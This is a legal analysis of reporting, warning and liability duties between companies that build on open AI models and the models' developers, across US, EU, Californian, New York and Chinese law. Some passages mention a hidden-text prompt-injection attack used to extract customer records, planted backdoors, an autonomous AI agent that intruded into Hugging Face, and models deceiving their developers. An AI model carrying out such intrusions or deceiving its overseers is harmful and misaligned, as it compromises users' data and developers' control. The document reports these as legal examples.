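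The integrator owes a duty mainly to its own users. The clinic firm has to repair its chatbot, switch it off or warn patients. It generally has no duty to protect the patients of an unrelated clinic that uses the same weights, because the common law rarely requires people to rescue strangers from a danger they did not create. Negligence law therefore gives the firm little reason to tell the developer. The volunteer who published the compressed file is in a different position because they supplied the danger to others, though a court might expect less of an unpaid hobbyist than of a company.

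Negligence law also gives the integrator little protection against its own financial losses. American courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as lost sales or the cost of replacing a model, when the claimant has no contract with the defendant. If the clinics cancelled their subscriptions because of the fault, the firm would probably have no claim against the developer. It might be able to make the developer share the cost of compensating an injured patient, subject to any indemnity the firm had accepted.

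A voluntary promise can create a further duty. If a developer offers a safety mailing list and integrators rely on it, the developer may have to run it with reasonable care. Someone injured because the list stopped without notice could argue that the integrator would have checked for warnings elsewhere if it hadn't been relying on the list. A developer that closes such a service should announce it publicly and tell its subscribers.

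### Warning about a fault discovered after release

Many American courts recognise a supplier's duty to warn about dangers it learns of after a sale, though courts in some states do not. The American Law Institute's influential restatement of product liability law (1998) lists four questions for deciding whether a reasonable supplier would give the warning. The table applies them to a free model.

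| Question | Application to a free model |
|---|---|
| Does the supplier know, or should it know, of a substantial risk? | Yes, if an integrator has sent a reproducible report of a dangerous fault |
| Can it identify the people who need a warning, and are they likely to be unaware of the risk? | Often only hosts, registered users and documented adapters |
| Can a warning reach them, and can they act on it? | Partly; integrators can add a filter or change models, but many may never see the notice |
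| Is the risk serious enough to justify the effort? | Usually yes for a notice about possible deaths; less clearly for a search for every derivative |

The second question is the hardest for an injured patient to answer in a claim against the developer of an open model. But posting a notice on the model's page takes little effort, and a court could reasonably expect the developer to do that without expecting it to find the travel company's phone app.

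A court may expect more of Meta because of its registration form. A developer that collects users' names and organisations can warn more people than one that allows anonymous downloads, so it has less excuse for not warning them. A developer that fears this extra duty might stop asking users to register.

The same restatement sets a much narrower duty to recall. Without a government order, a supplier is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if it starts a recall and carries it out carelessly. An integrator is therefore unlikely to persuade an American court that the developer had to withdraw the weights.

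### The developer as a component supplier

Under product liability, unlike negligence, an injured person may not have to prove carelessness. A company that supplies a component can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the company substantially participates in building the component into a product and the combination makes the product defective.

A fault in the original weights fits the first situation best. The developer would argue that a general-purpose model is closer to a raw material, which is not defective merely because someone uses it for an unsuitable job. That argument would be strong if the model card warned against medical use, but weaker if the developer had promoted the model for sorting patients' messages. A court would also have to decide whether weights are a product and whether giving them away counts as supplying them commercially.

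*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the second situation. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. She alleged that the app's chatbots had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* says the app's maker had argued that software was not a tangible good and so fell outside strict product liability.

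Garcia alleged that Google had invented the underlying model. According to Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, she also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, gave its maker access to cloud infrastructure and took a substantial part in integrating its models. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that these allegations were enough for the claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed.

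At that stage the court had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so it did not find that Google had done any of this. Google told Law360 that it had not made the app or any part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle suits by other families.

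The case settled before a trial or an appeal could decide whether Google was responsible. Other courts may find the 2025 order persuasive but do not have to follow it. The order is also hard to apply to most open models. The clinic's developer, for example, supplied no servers, had no partnership with the firm and did not know that the chatbot existed, so it did not participate in the integration.

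Under the American Law Institute's commentary, technical advice about a component does not by itself count as participation, which should reassure a developer worried about helping an integrator investigate a fault. Rerunning a test on the original weights and publishing a repair should be fairly safe. Designing the clinic's prompt and deciding which patients the chatbot should send to hospital would be much closer to what Garcia alleged.

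### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, removes much of the doubt about software by expressly treating it, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so it does not compensate the integrator for lost business.

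If the clinic firm launches its chatbot in Europe after that date, an injured patient can sue the firm even if the fault came from the original weights, because the firm is the manufacturer of the finished product. The patient may also be able to sue the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. Each liable company may have to pay the full amount, and the one that pays can then seek a share from the other. An "as is" clause cannot take away the patient's rights.

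The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository does not by itself count as commercial supply, so a volunteer who compresses models as a hobby should not be liable under the directive. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the software's defects.

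Large developers have less certainty. Llama's restrictions on use make it doubtful that the model is free and open-source software. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer have an open-source licence, but Google and Meta are businesses, so a court would have to decide whether they released the models in the course of a commercial activity. The directive's introductory text treats software as commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Meta asks for a name and date of birth before a Llama download, so that release might count as commercial, depending on what Meta does with the data.

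Two other rules affect reporting indirectly. A manufacturer usually has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within its control. The clinic firm could install a repaired model, so it would be unwise to ignore one. The developer could argue that it controlled only the publication of new weights.

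A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. This weakens the case for keeping few records to avoid liability. An integrator may start the case at a disadvantage if it lacks the logs, test results and copy of its report that would show what it knew and did. But the directive does not require the integrator to notify the developer, or the developer to reply; any such duty has to come from other laws.

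Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A patient sues under that national law, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country is late, its old rules still apply, though its courts have to interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can. Countries may differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An integrator that sells in several countries therefore has to check each one's law and the date it took effect.

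### Buying the missing contract

An integrator that wants an enforceable promise can buy one from a company other than the developer. The Apache and Open RAIL-M licenses both allow a company that redistributes a model to charge for support, a warranty or an indemnity. The company must make these promises only on its own behalf and protect the original developer from any resulting claims. The integrator can then hold that company to its promises, but still cannot demand anything from the developer.

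Red Hat sells such a service. When it introduced its AI version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux in 2024, the subscription included 24-hour support and legal protections for IBM's Granite models. Such packages commonly protect customers against intellectual-property claims, but that protection would not help the clinic firm if the model gave a patient dangerous advice.

A cloud host can also supply a contract, usually for running the model and keeping the service available, but the model's own licence still applies. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licences and use policies for models on its platform, including Llama 3.3, and makes customers responsible for complying with them. A customer that uses Llama 3.3 through Databricks therefore still has to follow Meta's rules, and paying Databricks does not commit Meta to anything.

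Standard support may cover server outages but not poor model outputs. Before paying for support, an integrator should check whether the contract covers the following points.

| Term to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Harmful or unreliable answers count as support requests | Otherwise the supplier may treat the clinic's failures as normal model behaviour |
| A named contact and a deadline for a first answer | The integrator can decide when to look for help elsewhere |
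| The supplier tests the fault on its own copy and on the original weights | The result shows whether the host's settings are responsible |
| The supplier forwards confirmed faults to the developer and passes back the reply | Otherwise the report may stop with the supplier |
| Advance notice of new versions and withdrawals, with time to test | The product does not change or stop without warning |
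| Prompt delivery of the developer's safety warnings | The integrator hears of faults that other companies find |
| A clear rule on who pays if the weights injure someone | General liability limits may leave the whole cost with the integrator |

A large customer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a five-person firm will probably have to accept the standard ones. The smaller firm can still compare suppliers by asking how each handled its last serious model fault. The answers may be more informative than a general promise of "enterprise support".

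The supplier's relationship with the developer matters as much as the wording of its contract with the integrator. A host that serves thousands of customers may have engineers who already talk to the developer. But if the host's agreement with the developer doesn't require the developer to respond, the host can promise only to ask. While it waits, the host can add a filter, restore an earlier version or offer another model, and the integrator should make sure its contract with the host requires at least one of these.

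## Reporting and corrective duties set by law

Unlike a support contract, legislation can bind an integrator and a developer that have never dealt with each other. Recent laws in the European Union, the United States and China create reporting duties for both, but nearly all the reports go to public authorities. Only an EU rule that starts in December 2027 and a Chinese rule from 2021 plainly require a company to notify the maker of a faulty component, and both concern security.

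### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed incident duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring or emergency patient triage, and AI in some products that EU safety law regulates, such as many medical devices. The clinic firm's chatbot decides which patients should call an ambulance, so it would probably count as high-risk if the firm sold it in Europe. The firm would be the system's *provider* because it markets the chatbot under its own name, and the clinics would be *deployers* because they use it.

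Suppose a patient dies after the chatbot offers him an appointment. The clinic must immediately inform the firm, then any importer or distributor and the national authority that polices product safety, under *Article 26* in the European Commission's online edition of the act. The Commission's draft guidelines define "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The clinic must also stop using the chatbot if it has reason to think that normal use endangers patients. If the clinic can't reach the firm, it takes on the firm's duty to report.

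The firm then has its own deadlines, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report to the national authority |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days after awareness |
| A person's death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days after awareness |

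These are maximum periods, and the firm has to report sooner if it establishes a likely link between the chatbot and the harm. The period can start when the deployer becomes aware, so the firm may have less time if the clinic is slow to tell it. But the firm can send an incomplete report and finish it later, which helps with a model fault because ten days may not be enough to write 2,000 test messages, run them on the original weights and check the answers.

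After reporting, the firm has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the chatbot in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An open model makes this rule easier to follow, because the firm can save the exact weights it was running and experiment on a copy.

If the firm has reason to think that the chatbot breaks the act's requirements, the European Commission's *Article 20* also requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the clinics, its importers and its EU representative. If the chatbot endangers people, the firm must investigate the cause with the clinic that reported the problem. The firm doesn't have to inform the model's developer under this article, so it could repair its own copy of the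 weights and satisfy the authority without ever telling the developer.

The authority might not tell the developer either. It must act within seven days and notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could in principle notice that several failed products used the same weights. But the article on reporting does not require the Commission to alert the developer, and a report that names only the chatbot would not show which weights it used.

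The man the nurse phoned in time would not appear in these reports, because the act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm or a breach of certain legal obligations. EU medical device law, which already applies, is broader and covers events that might have led to a death. If the chatbot is a medical device, the firm would report the near miss under that law, and the AI Act would add only a duty to report breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

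### The supplier's duty to cooperate

The act's rule on suppliers is the closest it comes to setting a duty between the two companies. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies an AI model for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. Complying includes investigating serious incidents, so an agreement should cover help with a report like the clinic firm's.

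The rule exempts people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are publishing a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Someone who publishes a script for compressing models under such a licence is therefore exempt, but releasing Gemma 4 under the Apache licence does not by itself exempt Google.

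It is unclear how the rule would work for an ordinary download, because Google cannot negotiate with every firm that downloads the weights and the Apache licence contains no terms on help with incidents. Lawmakers would have had little reason to exclude general-purpose models from the open-source exemption if a download did not count as "supply", though a developer might argue that it does not. Developers could publish standard terms for integrators to accept instead of negotiating with each one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary contract terms, but the provision that allows this covers tools, services, components and processes and does not mention models.

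The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, strengthened the supplier rule by adding AI models to the list of things a third party might supply and by making a breach punishable by a fine. The fine can be up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. Both companies have to make the agreement, so the clinic firm could itself be in breach if the developer never replies. An authority would probably take the firm's requests into account, so it should keep copies of them.

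When a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, a separate rule requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. This would be the act's clearest duty to tell an integrator about known faults, but the original provider can avoid it by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the documentation might be enough. The rule also refers to AI systems rather than models, so it may not help a firm that downloaded only weights.

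### What the 2026 amendments postponed

These duties will not help the clinic firm before December 2027. The amendments delayed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing safety law. Which date applies to the chatbot depends on whether it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

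On the most natural reading of the act, nobody has to send incident reports under Article 73 before December 2027. The duty covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. An unofficial edition of the act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026, which is formally correct because the amendments did not postpone the chapter on incident reporting.

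A system already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. Integrators might therefore hesitate to install a repaired model, because doing so could bring an old product under the full set of rules. A repair that does not change the product's purpose or structure may well not count as a significant change, but the amendments do not settle this.

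The guidelines on incident reports, which the act required by August 2025, are late too. The European Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, but had still not issued a final version in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The 24-hour limit for clinics therefore remains a proposal. The draft guidelines also exclude the separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025, introduction).

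A new rule in the act applies sooner, from 2 December 2026. It bans supplying AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must also "correct observed or reported misuse". The European Union explains in the introduction to its amendments that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributes the system, and it mentions open-source releases. A developer that ignores an integrator's report of such images from its image generator will then risk breaking the law, though the integrator has no duty to send the report.

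### Developers of general-purpose models

The model's developer has had other duties since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that explains what the model can and cannot do, and to keep it up to date. If the clinic firm proved that a model often failed to recommend an ambulance, the developer might have to add that limitation to the documentation. Integrators who read the new version would learn of the fault.

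A developer is exempt from this duty if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on use under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Apache-licensed models such as Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer could qualify. Llama probably does not, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and the Commission rejected licences with that kind of threshold in its July 2025 guidelines. An integrator may therefore have a stronger claim to documentation when the model's licence is restrictive than when it is permissive.

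Most adapters also have no documentation duty under this part of the act. In the same guidelines, the Commission suggested treating an adapter as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and compression uses almost none, so the adapter and the volunteer in the clinic's chain would not have this duty.

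The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of the number of calculations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. IBM trained its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 model on about 12 trillion tokens, which gives

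6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³,

or about 6 per cent of the threshold. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or reach justify it, but most models that a small firm can run on its own machines are well below the line.

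According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold must track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty also covers openly licensed models. A developer that put its model on the EU market before August 2025, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, has until August 2027 to comply. This duty does not require developers to warn integrators, though a developer might propose a warning as one of its corrective measures.

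### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Commitment 9, signatories agree to look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases. They also agree to help integrators, adapters and users report to them or to the AI Office, by telling these parties about direct reporting channels "if available". This condition weakens the commitment considerably, since a signatory without a channel has nothing to tell these parties about.

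The deadlines are more definite. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them.

| Incident in which the model is involved | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

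The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, the first deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the integrator's evidence can start the reporting period. If the clinic firm told a developer on 1 March that a patient had died and that the original weights failed the same test, the first report would be due by 11 March and an update by 8 April. If the firm wrote only that its chatbot had malfunctioned, the developer could more easily say that it did not yet know its model was involved.

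Several companies that release open models signed the code in 2025, including Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which has published the weights of some Grok models, signed only the chapter that contains Commitment 9. Meta publicly refused to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories that the Commission published that August. A company that refuses to sign still has the duties in the act, and has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

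Even when a developer has signed the code, Commitment 9 covers only its models with systemic risk. IBM signed, but its small Granite models are far below the threshold. If the clinic's chatbot ran on one of them, the code would not require IBM to report the patient's death or to tell the firm where to send its evidence.

### Reporting component vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices on the European market, contains the clearest duty to send a report upstream. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if the component is open source and the two have no contract. The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the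 relevant code or documentation with the maintainer, in a machine-readable format where appropriate.

For open models, this would reverse the usual position, in which an integrator reports only if it chooses to. It could also give developers useful fixes. An integrator that trained a small LoRA add-on to stop a hidden-text attack might have to give the developer the add-on or enough documentation to reproduce it. The developer does not have to use the fix, and the integrator would still have to test whatever the developer published instead.

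The duty starts on 11 December 2027. Companies can easily confuse it with the duty in Article 14, which has required manufacturers to report to public authorities since 11 September 2026.

| | Report to authorities (Article 14) | Report to the component's maintainer (Article 13(6)) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027 |
| Trigger | An attacker has exploited a vulnerability in the product, or a severe security incident has occurred | The manufacturer identifies a vulnerability in a component, exploited or not |
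| Recipient | The national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | The company or person that makes or maintains the component |
| Deadline | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report later | No fixed number of hours |
| Products already on the market | Included | Generally excluded unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them |

The Commission published guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Under the guidance, as summarised in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must report an attacked vulnerability in another company's component to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise, reporting to the authorities is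 voluntary, but the manufacturer must still handle the vulnerability and report it upstream.

Suppose that in January 2027 an attacker uses hidden text in a prescription to extract customers' records from the pharmacy firm's app. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the firm to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and to inform the affected users, but does not yet require it to tell the model's developer. If the same attack happened in January 2028 to an app released that month, the firm would also have to tell the maker of the vulnerable component. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

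The act excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules, so it might not cover the clinic's chatbot. It also generally does not cover a service that people use only through a website, although online processing that an app needs to work can count as part of the app. The act much more clearly covers the travel company's phone app, which contains a compressed model.

### Whether the act covers weights and unsafe answers

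The Cyber Resilience Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, and it defines software as computer code. Model weights are numbers, so a lawyer could argue that they are data rather than code. Another could respond that weights determine what the product does, much as code does, and that the act plainly covers AI systems. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act support this response, because they let some high-risk systems meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. Compliance could hardly make an AI system secure if the Cyber Resilience Act did not cover the model inside it.

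The second argument seems better, particularly when the download includes a chat template or other code as well as the weights. But no court has decided the point yet, and a product can be subject to the act even if some of its files are not separate components. A cautious integrator would report the vulnerability anyway, since sending the developer an unnecessary message takes little effort.

Even if the weights count as a component, the vulnerability has to be in them for the duty to report upstream to apply. NVIDIA's argument against CVE numbers for models would apply here too, since the weakness behind the hidden-text attack may lie in the pharmacy firm's software. A planted backdoor would be a much stronger case for an upstream report. Testing the original weights would help show how much the model contributes.

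Unsafe answers that involve no attacker fit the act's definition of a vulnerability less well. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", and "exploited" suggests that somebody takes advantage of the weakness. The act's requirements are also about protecting systems and data. A lawyer could argue that the chatbot's failure to recommend an ambulance still counts, because EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include any event that could harm the users of an information system. But authorities would probably treat the failure as a matter for product safety or medical device law. The pharmacy firm's wrong infant doses would fall outside the act for the same reasons.

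Long chains limit the duty further. The travel company got its model from whoever compressed the adapter's version, so it would report to the maker or maintainer of that component. If that person is a volunteer who publishes models outside any commercial activity, they are not a manufacturer under the act and have no duty to pass the report on. The travel company could satisfy a narrow reading of the rule by writing to the volunteer, and the report might never reach the developer of the original weights.

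The exact version may matter legally as well as technically. According to Sorena, a compliance software vendor, the Commission's March 2026 draft of the guidance limited the upstream duty to the component version the manufacturer had integrated. An integrator running an old version might therefore have to report a fault in it, but not have to test every later release.

A developer has a legal duty to handle such a report only if the act also applies to the developer. A company that supplies software commercially must publish a contact for vulnerability reports, have a disclosure policy and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Free and open-source software outside commercial activity is exempt, and organisations that support such software have lighter duties and face no fines. It is uncertain, as it is in product liability, whether Google or Meta supplies an Apache-licensed model commercially,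 so an integrator may be legally required to report to a developer that has no legal duty to respond.

### California and New York

American state laws focus on the developers of the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model reaches about 38 per cent of California's threshold.

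Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered weights or by a loss of control over the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk mainly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A single patient's death after bad advice from a model would almost certainly not qualify as a critical safety incident.

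SB 53 does not require the developer to notify integrators. The state can keep the reports confidential, and its yearly summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymized, so an integrator could not rely on it to learn that the model it uses had failed. The law does offer integrators two modest benefits. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way to contact it, along with the model's intended uses and restrictions. The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical incidents from the public, including an integrator's staff.

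SB 53 does not exempt openly released models, because it counts letting others use, modify or copy a model as deploying it. However, its computing threshold excludes nearly all the open models that a small company would run. An integrator has no reporting duty of its own under the law unless it trains models above that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act will give large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new state office, which is less time than the Californian law allows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to the Californian law. The amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will not require developers or integrators to tell each other about incidents.

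### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

A breach at Hugging Face shows how much these laws leave to the companies involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI agent carried out an entire intrusion and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. This was the intrusion by OpenAI's models that preceded the SAFE proposal.

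Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's detailed public account with OpenAI's short list. An outside integrator that wanted to protect itself against the same behaviour had to rely on what each company chose to publish. The difference in public detail does not show what the companies told each other privately.

The laws on AI incidents might not have closed this gap. OpenAI may have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, because it had signed the code. SB 53 might not have applied, since it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and counts an agent deceiving its developer only in limited circumstances. Under both laws, any report would have gone to a public authority, not Hugging Face. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to warn authorities and users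 did not start until September.

The same gap could affect anyone who downloads models. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed public models, and promised to contact affected parties directly "as required". If an attacker had altered a popular model, Hugging Face could have written to account holders who downloaded it, but not to everyone else with a copy. Integrators that had recorded a file hash before the breach could have checked their copies against it.

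A law can require one company to warn another. Under EU data protection law, a company that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. The pharmacy firm's cloud host, for example, would have to tell the firm if it leaked the firm's customer records. This duty works because the host knows who its customer is and the law requires a contract between them. The developer of a downloaded model often doesn't know who is using it and has no contract with them, so an equivalent rule for open models would probably have to accept a public notice instead of a direct message.

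### China's vulnerability rules

China already requires notice in both directions for security faults under its Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that provides a hardware or software network product must immediately notify the supplier of an upstream product or component when it finds a vulnerability there. It must also report vulnerabilities in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.

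If users need to install an update, the provider must also promptly tell those who may be affected about the risk and the repair, and give them the technical support they need. The provisions expressly include downstream manufacturers among these users. Providers must keep a channel open for vulnerability reports and save a record of what they receive for at least six months.

If these rules applied to open models, they would give integrators much of what they lack elsewhere. A Chinese company that found a backdoor in Qwen would have to tell Alibaba, and Alibaba would have to warn companies that build on Qwen. But the rules predate the spread of open language models and do not mention weights, so it is uncertain whether a free model file counts as a network product. Stanford CRFM found no disclosure process for Qwen, but this does not prove that Alibaba was breaking the rules, because they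 may not apply and because Alibaba may handle such reports through its general security team. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the rules cover security vulnerabilities, so they would probably not help with wrong medical advice.

The provisions also bar anyone from giving details of an undisclosed vulnerability to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's provider. A Chinese integrator could send a report on Llama to Meta, but it might break the law by sending the same report to CERT/CC or a foreign clearing house. Disclosure of a flaw that affects models from several countries would then be harder to coordinate, because the integrator would have to write to each developer separately and could not ask a foreign coordinator to manage the timing.

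Since 2023, China has also required companies that offer generative AI to the public to correct illegal output and report it to the authorities. Since 1 November 2025, network operators have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours. They must also oblige their security and maintenance contractors, by contract or similar means, to tell them about incidents. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. None of these measures creates a specific duty between an integrator and the developer of an open model.

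China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models that others build from it. But the framework is not binding, and it does not include a procedure for reporting such flaws.

### The duties compared

The table assumes a small company that builds a product on a downloaded model and has no contract with the developer.

| Duty | Applies from | Must the other company be told? | Position of a small integrator |
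|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incidents in high-risk systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The integrator's customers must tell it; it need not tell the developer | Must report to the national authority within 2, 10 or 15 days, and investigate |
| AI Act: written agreement with suppliers | The same dates | Only as far as the agreement provides | Can ask for help, but may be in breach itself if the developer will not sign |
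| AI Act and Commitment 9: models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | No; the developer reports to the AI Office | Has no duty, but its evidence can start the developer's deadline under the code |
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Affected users must be told, but not the component's maker | Must warn the authorities within 24 hours, with no fine for a late early warning |
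| Cyber Resilience Act: vulnerable components | 11 December 2027 | Yes, the component's maker or maintainer | Must report security faults and share fixes, but may have no right to a reply |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | Has no duty; may report a critical incident to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | Has no duty |
| China's vulnerability provisions | 1 September 2021 | Yes, the upstream supplier and affected downstream users | Must tell the supplier at once, and should receive warnings if weights count as a network product |
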